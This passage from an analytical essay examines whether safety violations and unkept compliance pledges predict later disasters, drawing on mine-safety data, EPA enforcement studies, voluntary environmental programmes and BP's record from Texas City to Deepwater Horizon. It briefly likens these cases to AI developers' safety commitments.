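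Those numbers limit what any forecast could achieve. Suppose MSHA had flagged 200 coal mines, about the number of mines of all kinds it could single out for special inspections in a year. A random list would have included two or three of the 18 mines where someone died. Even a perfect list would have had a positive predictive value of only 9%, because it would have included all 18 along with 182 mines where nobody died. Forecasting whether an AI developer will break a safety commitment is harder still, because the dozen or so companies with frontier safety frameworks provide far fewer cases than 11,000 mines.

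### What violations add to injuries

The predictors that remained in the study's models give some indication of how much violation histories add. The study used six models, which separately covered all injuries, traumatic injuries and deaths in coal mines and in other mines. According to its Appendix B, a mine's recent rate of all injuries remained in four of the six models. Underground work and a location in central Appalachia each remained in three. Injury rates across all the mines of the controlling company remained in two, which fits the evidence from Texas that sites with the same owner resemble each other.

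No measure of violations remained in more than one model. These measures included S&S violations per inspection hour, the share of violations involving high negligence, and the controlling company's penalty points. This suggests that violations add little to the predictions once injuries are known. Violations and injuries may still be related, because a regression tree tends to keep one of two overlapping predictors and drop the other.

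Morantz and colleagues also compared violations with injuries directly. They scored each mine in each quarter as follows:

score = log(1 + S&S violations) ÷ log(1 + regular inspection hours)

A higher score means worse compliance. For example, a hypothetical quarry where inspectors find 9 S&S violations in 99 hours scores log 10 ÷ log 100, or 0.50. A hypothetical coal mine where they find 49 in 999 hours scores log 50 ÷ log 1,000, or 0.57. The coal mine's score is worse, although inspectors find violations there about half as fast (4.9 per 100 hours, compared with 9.1 at the quarry). The logarithms keep a few extreme mines from dominating the analysis, but they also distort comparisons between mines with very different inspection hours. The researchers partly avoided this by grouping mines by size, and they report that other measures gave much the same results.

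In small coal mines, worse scores were strongly associated with more traumatic injuries. In large mines and in mines other than coal, the association was weak and sporadic. The analysis was exploratory, and because it compared violations with injuries in the same quarter, it did not test whether violations predict later injuries.

One possible reason for the weak link is that a count gives every S&S violation the same weight. *Machine Learning Classification Models for More Effective Mine Safety Inspections* similarly criticizes enforcement policy for relying on more frequent and more severe penalties without evidence of which infractions indicate a dangerous mine.

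Enforcement may also weaken the link, if it prevents injuries at the mines with the worst records. After MSHA's 2007 campaign, accidents fell by roughly 40% at surface mines and 20% at underground mines whose local offices had increased inspections the most, according to Gmeiner and Gmeiner. (They found no such response to an increase in fines earlier that year.)

### Do minor incidents foretell deaths?

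In 1931, Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers know this as the safety triangle, and many have taken it to mean that preventing small incidents will reduce deaths in proportion.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used data on 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading*, ran a similar test on 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. The table gives the factor by which each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death in the following year. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

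| Each additional incident | 2000–2012, unadjusted | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours worked and other incidents | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 1.13* |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01* | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01* | 1.04 |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Most of the apparent predictive power comes from exposure, since adjusting for it lowers the factor for a disabling injury from 6.63 to 1.37. In the later study, hours worked predicted deaths better than any type of incident did.

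The remaining association is small for a single incident but can add up. Each extra incident without injury multiplies the odds of a death by 1.03, so ten would raise them by about a third. Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the total working days they lost to injury. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none and worked the same hours. Without the adjustment for hours, they had 17 times the odds.

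Some of the remaining effect may reflect the type of mine, which neither study's models adjust for. Almost half of the mines in each study were sand and gravel operations. About three quarters of the incidents without injury in the earlier study were falls of the roof or the working face, which are mainly an underground hazard. A mine that reports many of them is probably underground, and may be more dangerous than a gravel pit for that reason alone.

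The results do not support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 incidents without injury would match the effect of one disabling injury, but they seem to have added the effects, and odds ratios should be multiplied. Multiplying gives about 25 incidents from the unadjusted figures and about 16 from the adjusted ones. The ratio varies too much with the method to be a useful rule for managers. Yorio and Moore also reject fixed ratios, and conclude only that fewer minor incidents should mean fewer deaths, by an unknown proportion.

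Deaths are so rare that most forecasts of one would be wrong, even when the difference in risk between mines is real. In the earlier data, about three mines in 1,000 had a death in a given year. If a mine with no lost days had that risk, a similar mine with more than 100 lost days would have a risk of about eight in 1,000, and 992 of every 1,000 such mines would have no death the next year. A previous death doesn't help much in predicting another either. Of the 574 mines that had a fatal year in the period, 505 had only one such year.

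Minor injuries and deaths also tend to have different causes. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) found in *Heinrich Revisited* that handling materials caused 46% of permanently disabling injuries and about a third of less serious ones, but was not among the ten main causes of death. Vehicles and other powered haulage caused 29% of deaths.

Dust explosions caused 9% of deaths but were not among the ten main causes of any category of non-fatal injury. Explosions and ignitions made up about 4% of the incidents that hurt nobody. A site can therefore have few injuries while the danger of an explosion grows, as BP's Texas City refinery did before 2005. In the 12 years before the Upper Big Branch disaster, three miners died there, one from a falling steel support, one in a roof collapse and one from an electric shock. Unlike those deaths, the mine's violations of the ventilation rules were a direct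 warning of an explosion, because the rules exist partly to stop methane building up.

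## Polluting plants that promised to police themselves

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, treats air polluters with bad records more harshly. A plant with an unresolved violation of the Clean Air Act counts as a violator, and especially serious or repeated violations make it a "high priority violator". Inspectors then visit more often, fines rise, and both the agency and the plant must meet deadlines for settling the case. The plant keeps that status until it has resolved every outstanding violation, however minor.

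Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe how this affected a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011 someone there closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had a minor release in 2012, much like earlier ones, that status doubled the fine. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

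The three economists also compiled records from 2007 to 2013 for 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors. The table groups plants by their status in the previous quarter and gives quarterly averages, so the violations it counts came after that status was recorded. The last column is the chance of a new violation divided by the chance of an inspection.

| Status in the previous quarter | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation | New violations per 100 inspections |
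|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.32% | 3.8 |
| Violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.24% | 13.8 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.34% | 23.6 |

A high priority violator was 29 times as likely as a compliant plant to receive a new violation in the next quarter. Much of that gap probably comes from detection, since inspectors visited high priority violators almost five times as often. Per inspection, the ratio falls to about six, which is still large. This adjustment is rough because plants report some violations themselves. The figures are also not adjusted for size or industry, even though the sample includes both refineries and colleges.

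High priority violator status is more useful for deciding which plants to watch than for predicting what any one of them will do. High priority violators had no new violation in the next quarter more than 90% of the time. Compliant plants accounted for slightly more than half of all new violations because they made up 95.6% of the observations.

High priority violator status may also reflect a plant's equipment more than its managers. Among high priority violators that had invested in pollution control in the previous quarter, 49% returned to compliance and 26% became ordinary violators. If a plant keeps breaking the law because of an old boiler, replacing the boiler can turn a bad record into a good one by the next year, under the same managers.

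Punishing repeat offenders more harshly seems to reduce pollution considerably. In the published version of the study, Blundell and colleagues (2020) simulated what would happen if fines no longer rose with a plant's status. Pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines to keep damage at its actual level. A plant that pays little for a first violation but expects to pay heavily for later ones has a reason to fix the problem early, so the agency rarely has to impose the heavy fine.

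These figures depend on a model in which plants weigh the cost of new equipment against the expected cost of enforcement. A study by Blundell alone, which used plants in nearby southern states for comparison, also suggests that the prospect of escalating penalties affects compliance. As with the Texas scoring system, the threat attached to a bad record may help the regulator more than the information in it.

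A plant can also lose its high priority label without changing its conduct. The EPA revised its criteria in August 2014 (Brogdon, 2014, *EPA Revises "High-Priority Violation" Enforcement Policy*), and fewer violations have qualified since. In a letter to the agency, the Environmental Integrity Project (2018), a watchdog group, complained that the EPA had stopped flagging some high priority cases in its public database in 2015 without showing whether the plants had resolved them. Previously, the EPA removed the flag only after a plant had returned to compliance and paid a penalty. A search of the database for plants with clean records after 2015 could therefore have included some with serious violations still open.

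### Forecasting a failed inspection

Statistical models can combine a plant's record with other information to forecast which plants will fail an inspection. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes such models for water pollution, which use the type of plant, the type of permit and breaches of numeric discharge limits. It also warns about systems that rely on public reports. In a national Chinese dataset, inspectors could not verify about a quarter of pollution complaints, and the number of complaints varied with local income and internet access.

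Chicago has tested a similar model on restaurants. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) reports a simulation in which the first half of the inspections found 69% of the restaurants with critical violations when the model set the order, compared with about 50% for a random order. On average, inspections in the model's order found these restaurants seven days earlier than the city had.

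The model's predictors included past violations and the inspector's strictness. According to *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021), the city sorted its inspectors into six groups by how often they found critical violations, and the model used the inspector's group to calculate each restaurant's risk. This makes sense for predicting an inspection's result, but it means two equally dirty kitchens could get different scores because one had the stricter inspector.

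### The Audit Policy

These forecasts concern whether a plant will break the law. The EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, makes it possible to study whether a plant keeps a promise. A plant that uses the policy makes a self-regulation pledge, an undertaking to find, report and correct its own breaches. In exchange, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty for the breach that the plant has reported and gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, set out the main conditions:

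- The plant found the breach through its own audits or compliance system, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days, before a regulator was likely to have found the breach anyway.
- It corrected the breach, usually within 60 days, and took steps to prevent another.
- The breach caused no serious harm and did not resemble one that the plant had committed in the past several years.

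Nearly 3,500 plants reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. An AI developer makes a similar promise when it commits, in a frontier safety framework, to test its own models and act on the results. But a regulator can inspect the plants at any time, and they promise to look for breaches of existing law.

A pledge is informative only if its demands deter careless companies from making it. Toffel and Short argue that the Audit Policy deters them better than most voluntary programmes do, because a plant has to pay for regular audits and admit a breach to the agency that can punish it. This certainly demands more of a company than signing a declaration of good intentions, such as the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on the purpose of a corporation.

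However, the admission may do a company little harm. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. The users tended to be larger, and they were more likely to disclose reporting violations than serious emissions or permit violations. Disclosing a missing form does not show that a company would also disclose a leak.

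EPA staff disagreed about what these disclosures meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a plant that reported itself would seem less suspicious. Another thought a plant with one mistake was probably making others, and a former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to see disclosures as a warning sign.

### How to compare pledgers with other plants

The same two researchers ran the closest available test of whether a compliance record predicts promise-keeping. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied plants regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find the conditions under which a plant that had pledged to police itself was likely to improve its compliance.

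Plants choose whether to pledge, so those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their later records. Earlier research by the pair found, for example, that plants were more likely to report themselves after a period of closer scrutiny. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections encouraged self-reporting, but it compared self-reporting companies with ones that regulators had caught. Regulators had probably scrutinized those companies closely too, which would make any effect of scrutiny hard to detect.

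In their 2008 study of the Audit Policy, Toffel and Short dealt with this problem by matching pledging plants with plants that had not pledged. Each comparison plant was in the same narrowly defined industry as the pledging plant and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the pledge.

The researchers then compared how the two groups changed. If pledging plants improve more than their matches, the extra improvement is the estimated effect of the pledge. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new technology or a change of government, cancels out. So does regression to the mean, as long as the earlier records of the two groups were equally unusual. Matching cannot remove differences that do not appear in the data. If a plant hires a capable new environmental manager who makes the pledge and repairs the equipment, the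 estimated effect of the pledge will include the improvement from the repairs.

The 2008 study gives some of its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a plant with an 80% chance of a toxic spill in a given year has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Here the odds ratio compares the change in the two groups:

odds ratio = (pledgers' odds after ÷ pledgers' odds before) ÷ (other plants' odds after ÷ other plants' odds before)

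A ratio of 1 means pledgers changed no more than the others. Toffel and Short found a ratio of 0.57 for the chance of having any accidental toxic release in a year. Suppose both groups start with a 50% chance of a release, which is odds of 1, and the plants without a pledge stay there. The pledgers' odds would then fall by 43%, to 0.57, so their chance of a release would fall by 14 percentage points, to 36%.

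### Threats and inspections

Short and Toffel found in 2010 that plants were more likely to follow through on a pledge to police themselves if they made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, and if inspectors were watching them and their competitors closely. Their explanation is that managers who choose to pledge feel some obligation to carry it out, which regular inspection supports but a threat can undermine.

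A simpler explanation for the effect of threats is that they change which plants make pledges. A plant that pledges without being threatened probably wanted to improve anyway, while a threatened plant may pledge only to escape punishment. Threats would then bring in companies that had little commitment to begin with, rather than weaken anyone's commitment. Under either explanation, a promise made to avoid a penalty is weaker evidence of what the company will do, but a regulator deciding whether to make threats would need to know which explanation is right.

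Inspecting a plant's competitors might help for a different reason. Audits and repairs cost money, and a plant that pays for them is less likely to lose business if its rivals have to pay too.

### Do poor compliers follow through less?

Short and Toffel conclude that plants with poor compliance records are significantly less likely to keep their commitments. If they are right, this is the most direct evidence available that a bad record should lower confidence in a promise. But there are several reasons to be cautious.

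Plants with poor records can follow through on their pledges less often and still improve. They may improve without any pledge, because of enforcement or because an unusually bad spell has ended. If those that pledged improve only as much as similar plants that did not, they show no benefit from the pledge.

A more basic difficulty is that outsiders rarely see whether the audits take place, so researchers have to judge by results such as clean inspections. A plant might audit itself, find that it needs a new filter, and fail an inspection because it cannot yet afford one. Another might drop its audits and pass because its equipment is new. The inspection results would then suggest that the second plant kept its promise to keep looking for problems, when only the first did.

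The seriousness of this problem depends on whether audits improve compliance, and the evidence is divided. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) reviews two studies that account for companies choosing whether to audit. Khanna and Widyawati found better compliance with the Clean Air Act at plants whose parent companies said they had an auditing programme. Evans, Liu and Stafford's own study found that audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous-waste law in Michigan. The studies cover different laws, measure compliance over different periods, and differ in whether they looked for audits at the plant or at the parent company. If audits often make no difference to compliance, a failed inspection is weak evidence of whether a plant kept its promise to carry them out.

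Michigan offers a more direct measure, because a plant there must notify the state before an audit if it wants immunity from penalties for what the audit finds. Between 1998 and 2003, at 155 of the 171 companies with more than one Michigan plant, either every plant filed a notice or none did. This pattern may not reflect a company-wide attitude to self-policing. If most plants never file, many companies will have none that do simply by chance. A notice also shows only that a plant intended to audit.

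Inspectors' suspicions could also explain part of the result. An inspector who sees a disclosure as a warning sign may search more thoroughly at a plant with a bad record, and so find more violations. Toffel and Short's 2008 study found that these plants did not receive more inspections than similar plants that had not reported themselves, but it could not measure how thoroughly inspectors searched on each visit.

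The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that a pledge from a plant with a poor record is less likely to lead to better compliance than one from a plant with a good record. This is a reason to give a company with a poor record little credit for a promise, but it is not good evidence that the promise makes the company a worse risk than a similar one that made no promise.

### Spills instead of inspections

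Toffel and Short's 2008 study of the Audit Policy supports this more modest reading with a different outcome, the number of "one-time releases". These are toxic emissions outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured or overfilled tank. Regular audits should prevent some of them by catching worn equipment and lapsed training. The count doesn't depend on what inspectors find, but plants report the releases themselves, and a careless plant may miss some.

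After matching, the study had 19,986 plants, including 688 that had reported a violation under the policy. It followed them from two years before the report to five years after. The analysis of releases used a smaller group because only some plants have to disclose releases. Plants that reported themselves went on to have 20% fewer releases than their matches, or about 0.35 fewer a year at plants that had averaged 1.7.

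Nearly all of the benefit appeared at plants with good records, which the researchers defined as no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the report or the two years before. Among these plants, those that had pledged had 23% fewer releases than matched plants that had not. Among plants with poor records, the difference was 7%, which could easily be chance. The gap between 23% and 7% could also be chance. If pledges worked equally well in both groups, a gap this large would turn up about 6% of the time.

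The chance of having any release in a year shows the same pattern. The odds ratio was 0.55 for pledgers with good records and 0.93, which is close to no effect, for those with poor ones. The method compares each plant with itself over time, so both ratios are based only on plants that had a release in some years and none in others. They leave out any pledgers that never had a release, before or after pledging.

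Pledgers with poor records therefore did about as well as similar plants that made no pledge. This agrees with the 2010 finding that poor compliers follow through less. The two studies are not fully independent, since the same researchers examined the same policy over many of the same years.

The definition of a poor record is also crude. A single citation in three years was enough, so the group mixes plants that filed a report late with plants that kept releasing toxic gas. If only the second kind break their promises, the group's average would understate how well a very bad record predicts broken promises. A plant with a very bad history could also count as good if its last violation was four years earlier.

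Inspectors seem to have drawn the same distinction between good and poor records. The EPA did not promise fewer inspections to plants that pledged to police themselves, but plants with good records received 23% fewer after they reported themselves. Plants with poor records received no such reduction. In the 2011 version of the study, Toffel and Short describe the reduction as warranted because plants that reported themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

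Rewarding pledges this way carries a risk. In Stafford's (2008) model, plants commit some violations by accident and others on purpose. Lighter enforcement for plants that report themselves leads them to find and fix more of the accidental ones. But under reasonable conditions it can also make deliberate violations more attractive, since inspectors come less often. A company could then be sincere about its audits and still break the law when doing so is profitable. The improvement in Toffel and Short's data suggests this was not the usual outcome, but that improvement is an average, so a few plants may still have behaved this way.

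### Environmental certificates

Unlike the Audit Policy, which is a bargain with a regulator, ISO 14001 is a promise that a company makes to the public. The International Organization for Standardization launched this environmental management standard in 1996. To gain a certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, decide who is responsible for what and prepare to correct problems. Setting up the system and having it audited can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000. Any company may join, whatever its record, and can keep its certificate without showing better compliance with the law.

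In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 US plants that were major air polluters, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that a plant spent out of compliance with clean-air rules by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

On the averages Potoski and Prakash report, certified plants spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The larger estimate appears only after a statistical adjustment for the kinds of plants that choose to join. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because a plant in trouble may join to repair its reputation, which would hide some of the benefit. But it assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it joins. Potoski and Prakash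 say the result holds without this assumption, but it then depends on another assumption about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. Certification may improve compliance, but the size of the improvement is doubtful.

They also looked separately at plants with perfect past records and found a smaller benefit, 6.5 points. From this they infer that certification helps plants with imperfect records more, the opposite of the pattern under the Audit Policy. The difference of 1.2 points is too small to support that conclusion, because the standard error of the main estimate alone is 3.4 points. It also gives little reason to doubt Toffel and Short's results.

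The plants' past records predicted later compliance much better than the certificate did. Other things being equal, a plant that had been out of compliance throughout 1995 and 1996 spent about 28 percentage points more of 2000 and 2001 out of compliance than one with a perfect record. This is better evidence than most that violations predict later violations, because it spans more than three years and adjusts for industry, number of employees and earlier inspections. But both records concern the same body of law at the same plant, and closer scrutiny of plants with bad records may explain part of the difference.

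Certification did not distinguish good plants from bad. Plants that had been out of compliance about half the time were the most likely to join, with a predicted chance of 1.8%, compared with about 1% both for plants that had always complied and for plants that never had. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the best plants may have had little to gain from a certificate and that the cost may have deterred the worst.

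### Responsible Care

The American Chemistry Council, the trade association for US chemical companies, requires its members to join Responsible Care, a programme that asks companies to set up an environmental management system. According to Potoski and Prakash, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that the programme did not appear to improve members' performance on emissions. Toffel and Short cite the same study as a case where self-regulation was associated with a decline in performance. On either account, joining did not indicate that a company would pollute less.

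One likely reason is that companies had to make the promise to stay in the association, so making it didn't show which of them meant it. The association threatened to expel companies that consistently fell short, but the threat would have worked only if members believed it.

Potoski and Prakash suggest that ISO 14001 improved compliance because it required outside audits. Managers and regulators repeatedly told them that these audits helped to stop companies from shirking. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that plants under heavy inspection were more likely to keep their commitments, but nobody has shown that audits explain why ISO 14001 and Responsible Care had different results. The studies also measured different outcomes, compliance with clean-air rules for ISO 14001 and emissions for Responsible Care. Clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping, not a quantity of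 pollution, so a plant could improve its compliance while emitting as much as before. ISO 14001 might have done no better than Responsible Care on emissions, and Responsible Care might have improved compliance.

Other voluntary programmes have mixed results. Potoski and Prakash cite research showing that companies in the EPA's 33/50 programme substantially reduced their releases of the targeted chemicals. But in a federal climate programme, electricity companies that promised to cut emissions did not reduce their carbon dioxide any more than companies that stayed out. Toffel and Short also cite a 2008 review by Darnall and Sides, which pooled several studies and concluded that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did not improve more than non-participants. Knowing only that a company had joined such a programme therefore gave little reason to expect it to become cleaner than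 its competitors.

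## BP's safety promises after the Texas City explosion

The Audit Policy studies compare hundreds of plants but give little detail about any one of them. Investigators have documented the oil company BP far more closely. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005, BP agreed with OSHA to repair the refinery's safety systems within four years. In October 2009 OSHA found that BP had not finished the repairs, and less than six months later a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. This sequence alone does not show that the unkept promise predicted the blowout.

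### The explosion and the record before it

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery, the third-largest in the United States, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour from the liquid. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment, and injured another 180 people, according to the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

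OSHA's file on the refinery gave little warning. In the previous 20 years the agency had cited it for three wilful and 82 serious violations and collected $77,860 in penalties. It had made only one planned inspection of the refinery's process safety, in 1998. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations, meaning that BP had intentionally disregarded the law or been plainly indifferent to it. Some of the problems were years old. For example, managers had never completed a legally required study of the unit's pressure-relief system. The earlier record was short partly because inspectors had seldom looked, which makes it a clear case of detection bias.

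BP's internal records showed safety at the refinery getting worse before the explosion. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Staff completed 79% of process-safety tasks on target, down from 95%. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

### Personal safety and process safety

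On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. It is usually known as the Baker Panel. The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing injuries such as those from slips and falls. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, mainly by keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. The panel found that BP had become much better at personal safety and had mistaken this for evidence that its processes were safe.

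Before the explosion, Texas City's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, even though three workers had died there in 2004. That July, its managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was the site's best ever. The CSB found that senior executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

A company can do well at one kind of safety and badly at the other because they depend on different work. Handrails and better boots prevent falls but do nothing for a corroded pipe. In the mine data, too, the common causes of minor injuries are often not the common causes of death. Explosions are also too rare to show up in most years' figures. A refinery with a 2% chance of an explosion each year is more likely than not to go 30 years without one, and until then its injury rate may look no different from that of a refinery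 without that danger.

Bonuses made the problem worse. Injury rates counted towards managers' pay, but in 2003 BP stopped counting the completion of process-safety tasks. The refinery's process-safety manager said that completion had fallen since then. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion pointed out that a manager who saved money on maintenance might leave before anything broke.

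Other companies also used injury rates to judge process safety, according to the Baker Panel, though it made no findings about them. This mistake therefore does little to distinguish BP from its competitors, however much it mattered at Texas City.

### What BP agreed to do

OSHA's *Settlement Agreement*, signed on 22 September 2005, required BP to pay $21.4 million and to hire outside experts to audit the refinery's process safety. BP had to carry out all their feasible recommendations and explain in writing any decision not to follow one. BP admitted no violation. The agreement was to last four years, or less if BP finished early.

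This agreement was closer to a safety commitment than most legal duties are, because BP promised to follow recommendations that nobody had yet written. But unlike a purely voluntary pledge, it allowed OSHA to fine BP for each repair it failed to make.

In March 2006, a year after the Texas City explosion, a corroded BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska spilled more than 200,000 gallons of crude oil, the largest spill on the state's North Slope. A second leak in August forced BP to shut down part of the oilfield. The company had not sent a cleaning device through the first pipeline since 1998, and its Alaskan subsidiary later pleaded guilty to a pollution offence. The leaks killed nobody, but neglected maintenance was a cause, as it had been at Texas City.

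The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that all five of BP's US refineries had significant process-safety problems. Its consultants had found staff ignoring thinning pipes and falling behind on equipment tests, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. The Independent reported that BP agreed to adopt all ten of the panel's recommendations and to accept an independent monitor for five years. By then BP had made separate promises about the same kind of hazard to a regulator and to the public.

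### What OSHA found in 2009

OSHA returned in May 2009 to check on the repairs. Its *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* lists 270 failures to do what the settlement required. In 242 of them, BP had not applied an industry standard for automatic emergency shutdown systems, even though the outside auditor had recommended doing so in June 2006. The other 28 were for missing studies of pressure-relief devices, a kind of study BP had also left unfinished before the explosion.

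The inspectors also reported 439 new wilful violations, 411 of them for deficiencies in individual pressure-relief devices. The proposed penalties totalled a record $87.4 million. OSHA withdrew 29 of the unkept items because it had counted them twice, which left 241 and reduced the total penalties by $6.1 million.

The U.S. Department of Labor (2010) acknowledged that BP had made many safety changes, but said it had failed to meet several "extremely important" terms of the settlement. BP said the settlement had required 660 repairs and other actions, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP settles charges from follow-up probe of Texas City blast* (2012). The 241 unkept items therefore do not show that BP broke most of its promises. Nor can they be divided by 660 to find the share left undone, because they all came under two provisions of the agreement and OSHA counted each instance separately.

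Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath* reported that BP contested all of the citations. On 21 September 2009, the day before the deadline, BP had asked OSHA for more time. The refinery's manager told reporters that its efforts on process safety were among the most strenuous the industry had ever seen, according to Claims Journal (2009). In 2012 BP and OSHA were still arguing over whether good engineering allowed certain relief valves to lose between 3% and 5% of their set pressure at the inlet.

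BP may have neglected the promise, or it may have worked hard and underestimated the job. The difference matters for predicting whether it would keep another promise, but less for predicting an accident, because a missing shutdown system is dangerous whatever the reason.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Another company, Transocean, owned the rig and employed most of its crew. A third, Halliburton, had cemented the well.

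Managers from BP and Transocean were on the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Hours before the explosion, BP's supervisors and the crew misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. A rig's injury record does not show whether the cement in its well will hold. After the explosion, Transocean still told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and it awarded its executives safety bonuses.

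Someone judging BP at the end of 2009 could have found its low injury rates reassuring, but its unfinished repairs were better evidence about the risk of a blowout. The repairs concerned whether BP maintained the barriers between people and explosive materials, even though they did not involve wells.

Better evidence, such as a record of unkept repair promises, can still be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that a large oil company has a 1% chance of a disaster in the next year, and that unkept repair promises are five times as common among companies about to have a disaster as among other companies. A company with such a record would then have just under a 5% chance of a disaster that year.

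The location of the disaster also counts against the prediction. OSHA's findings were most relevant to Texas City, and no explosion on the scale of the one in 2005 happened there before BP sold the refinery in 2013, although a compressor fire in April 2010 led to 40 days of toxic emissions. OSHA's pressure may have prevented a second explosion. If so, the warning was accurate and useful, even though it looks like a false alarm.

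### Different managers and contractors

BP's refining subsidiary signed the settlement, but its exploration business drilled the Macondo well, which blew out in 2010. The people who postponed repairs in Texas did not choose the well's design or interpret the pressure test. In 2014 a federal judge assigned 67% of the fault for the blowout to BP and the rest to two contractors, Transocean (30%) and Halliburton (3%), so even someone who judged BP's character perfectly would have missed part of the cause.

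Some evidence suggests that the businesses shared a weakness. The CSB describes a 2004 internal audit of 35 BP business units, which found that managers did not properly understand or control major hazards. BP completed the audit before either disaster, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. But the audit did not compare BP with other oil companies, which might have done no better.

The Alaska leaks were better evidence than the refinery repairs about the part of BP that later had the Macondo blowout, because the exploration and production business that ran the leaking pipelines also drilled BP's wells. Having failures at both Texas City and Alaska also made it harder to blame one badly run site. But cleaning a pipeline is routine maintenance, while the decisions at Macondo were about how to seal a difficult well, and a company that does the first well may still do the second badly.

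### Choosing a case because disaster followed

Few people outside the industry would remember BP's unfinished repairs if the well had not blown out. To learn how well a record like BP's predicts disaster, we would have to count how many of the companies that had one in 2009 later had a disaster. Looking backwards from a disaster will nearly always turn up a warning, because most large companies have some bad inspections in their files.

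That count is hardly possible here, because few companies have signed a comparable agreement and then failed to meet it. BP's other refineries are a rough substitute. The Baker Panel found similar weaknesses at all five refineries, but the other four had no explosion like the one at Texas City in the years that followed. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links Texas City to a naphtha release that killed two workers in 2022 at the Toledo refinery, which BP owned jointly with another company. That release happened too late to be much of a test of the 2007 findings.

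BP's safety record looks far worse than other refiners'. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, used OSHA data to calculate in 2010 that BP accounted for 97% of the flagrant violations inspectors found at US refineries over about three years. For a gap that large, either refiners must have differed in how careless they were, or inspectors must have examined refineries or counted violations very differently from one company to another.

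BP's violation count partly reflects how OSHA inspected its refineries and counted what it found. The agency inspected Texas City 17 times in the four years to October 2009, and the 439 new violations from that year's inspection make up a large part of BP's total. OSHA can cite each instance of a violation separately or group them together, and at Texas City it cited them separately, which can greatly increase the count. Of the 301 wilful violations it cited after the explosion, the settlement lists 173 as relating to the contractors' trailers and their attached electrical equipment. BP's record was probably still worse than its competitors', but the 97% figure doesn't measure how much worse.

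This objection applies less to the repairs BP promised but did not complete than to its total number of violations. OSHA was checking whether BP had met specific commitments by a deadline, and more inspections could not make completed work count as a broken promise. But other refiners had no such list of commitments, and some might also have failed to complete one if they had.

The violation count also did not predict the explosion that killed seven workers at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, on 2 April 2010, 18 days before the Gulf blowout. The refinery belonged to Tesoro, which had a tiny share of the industry's flagrant violations, so a regulator who had concentrated entirely on BP would have missed it.

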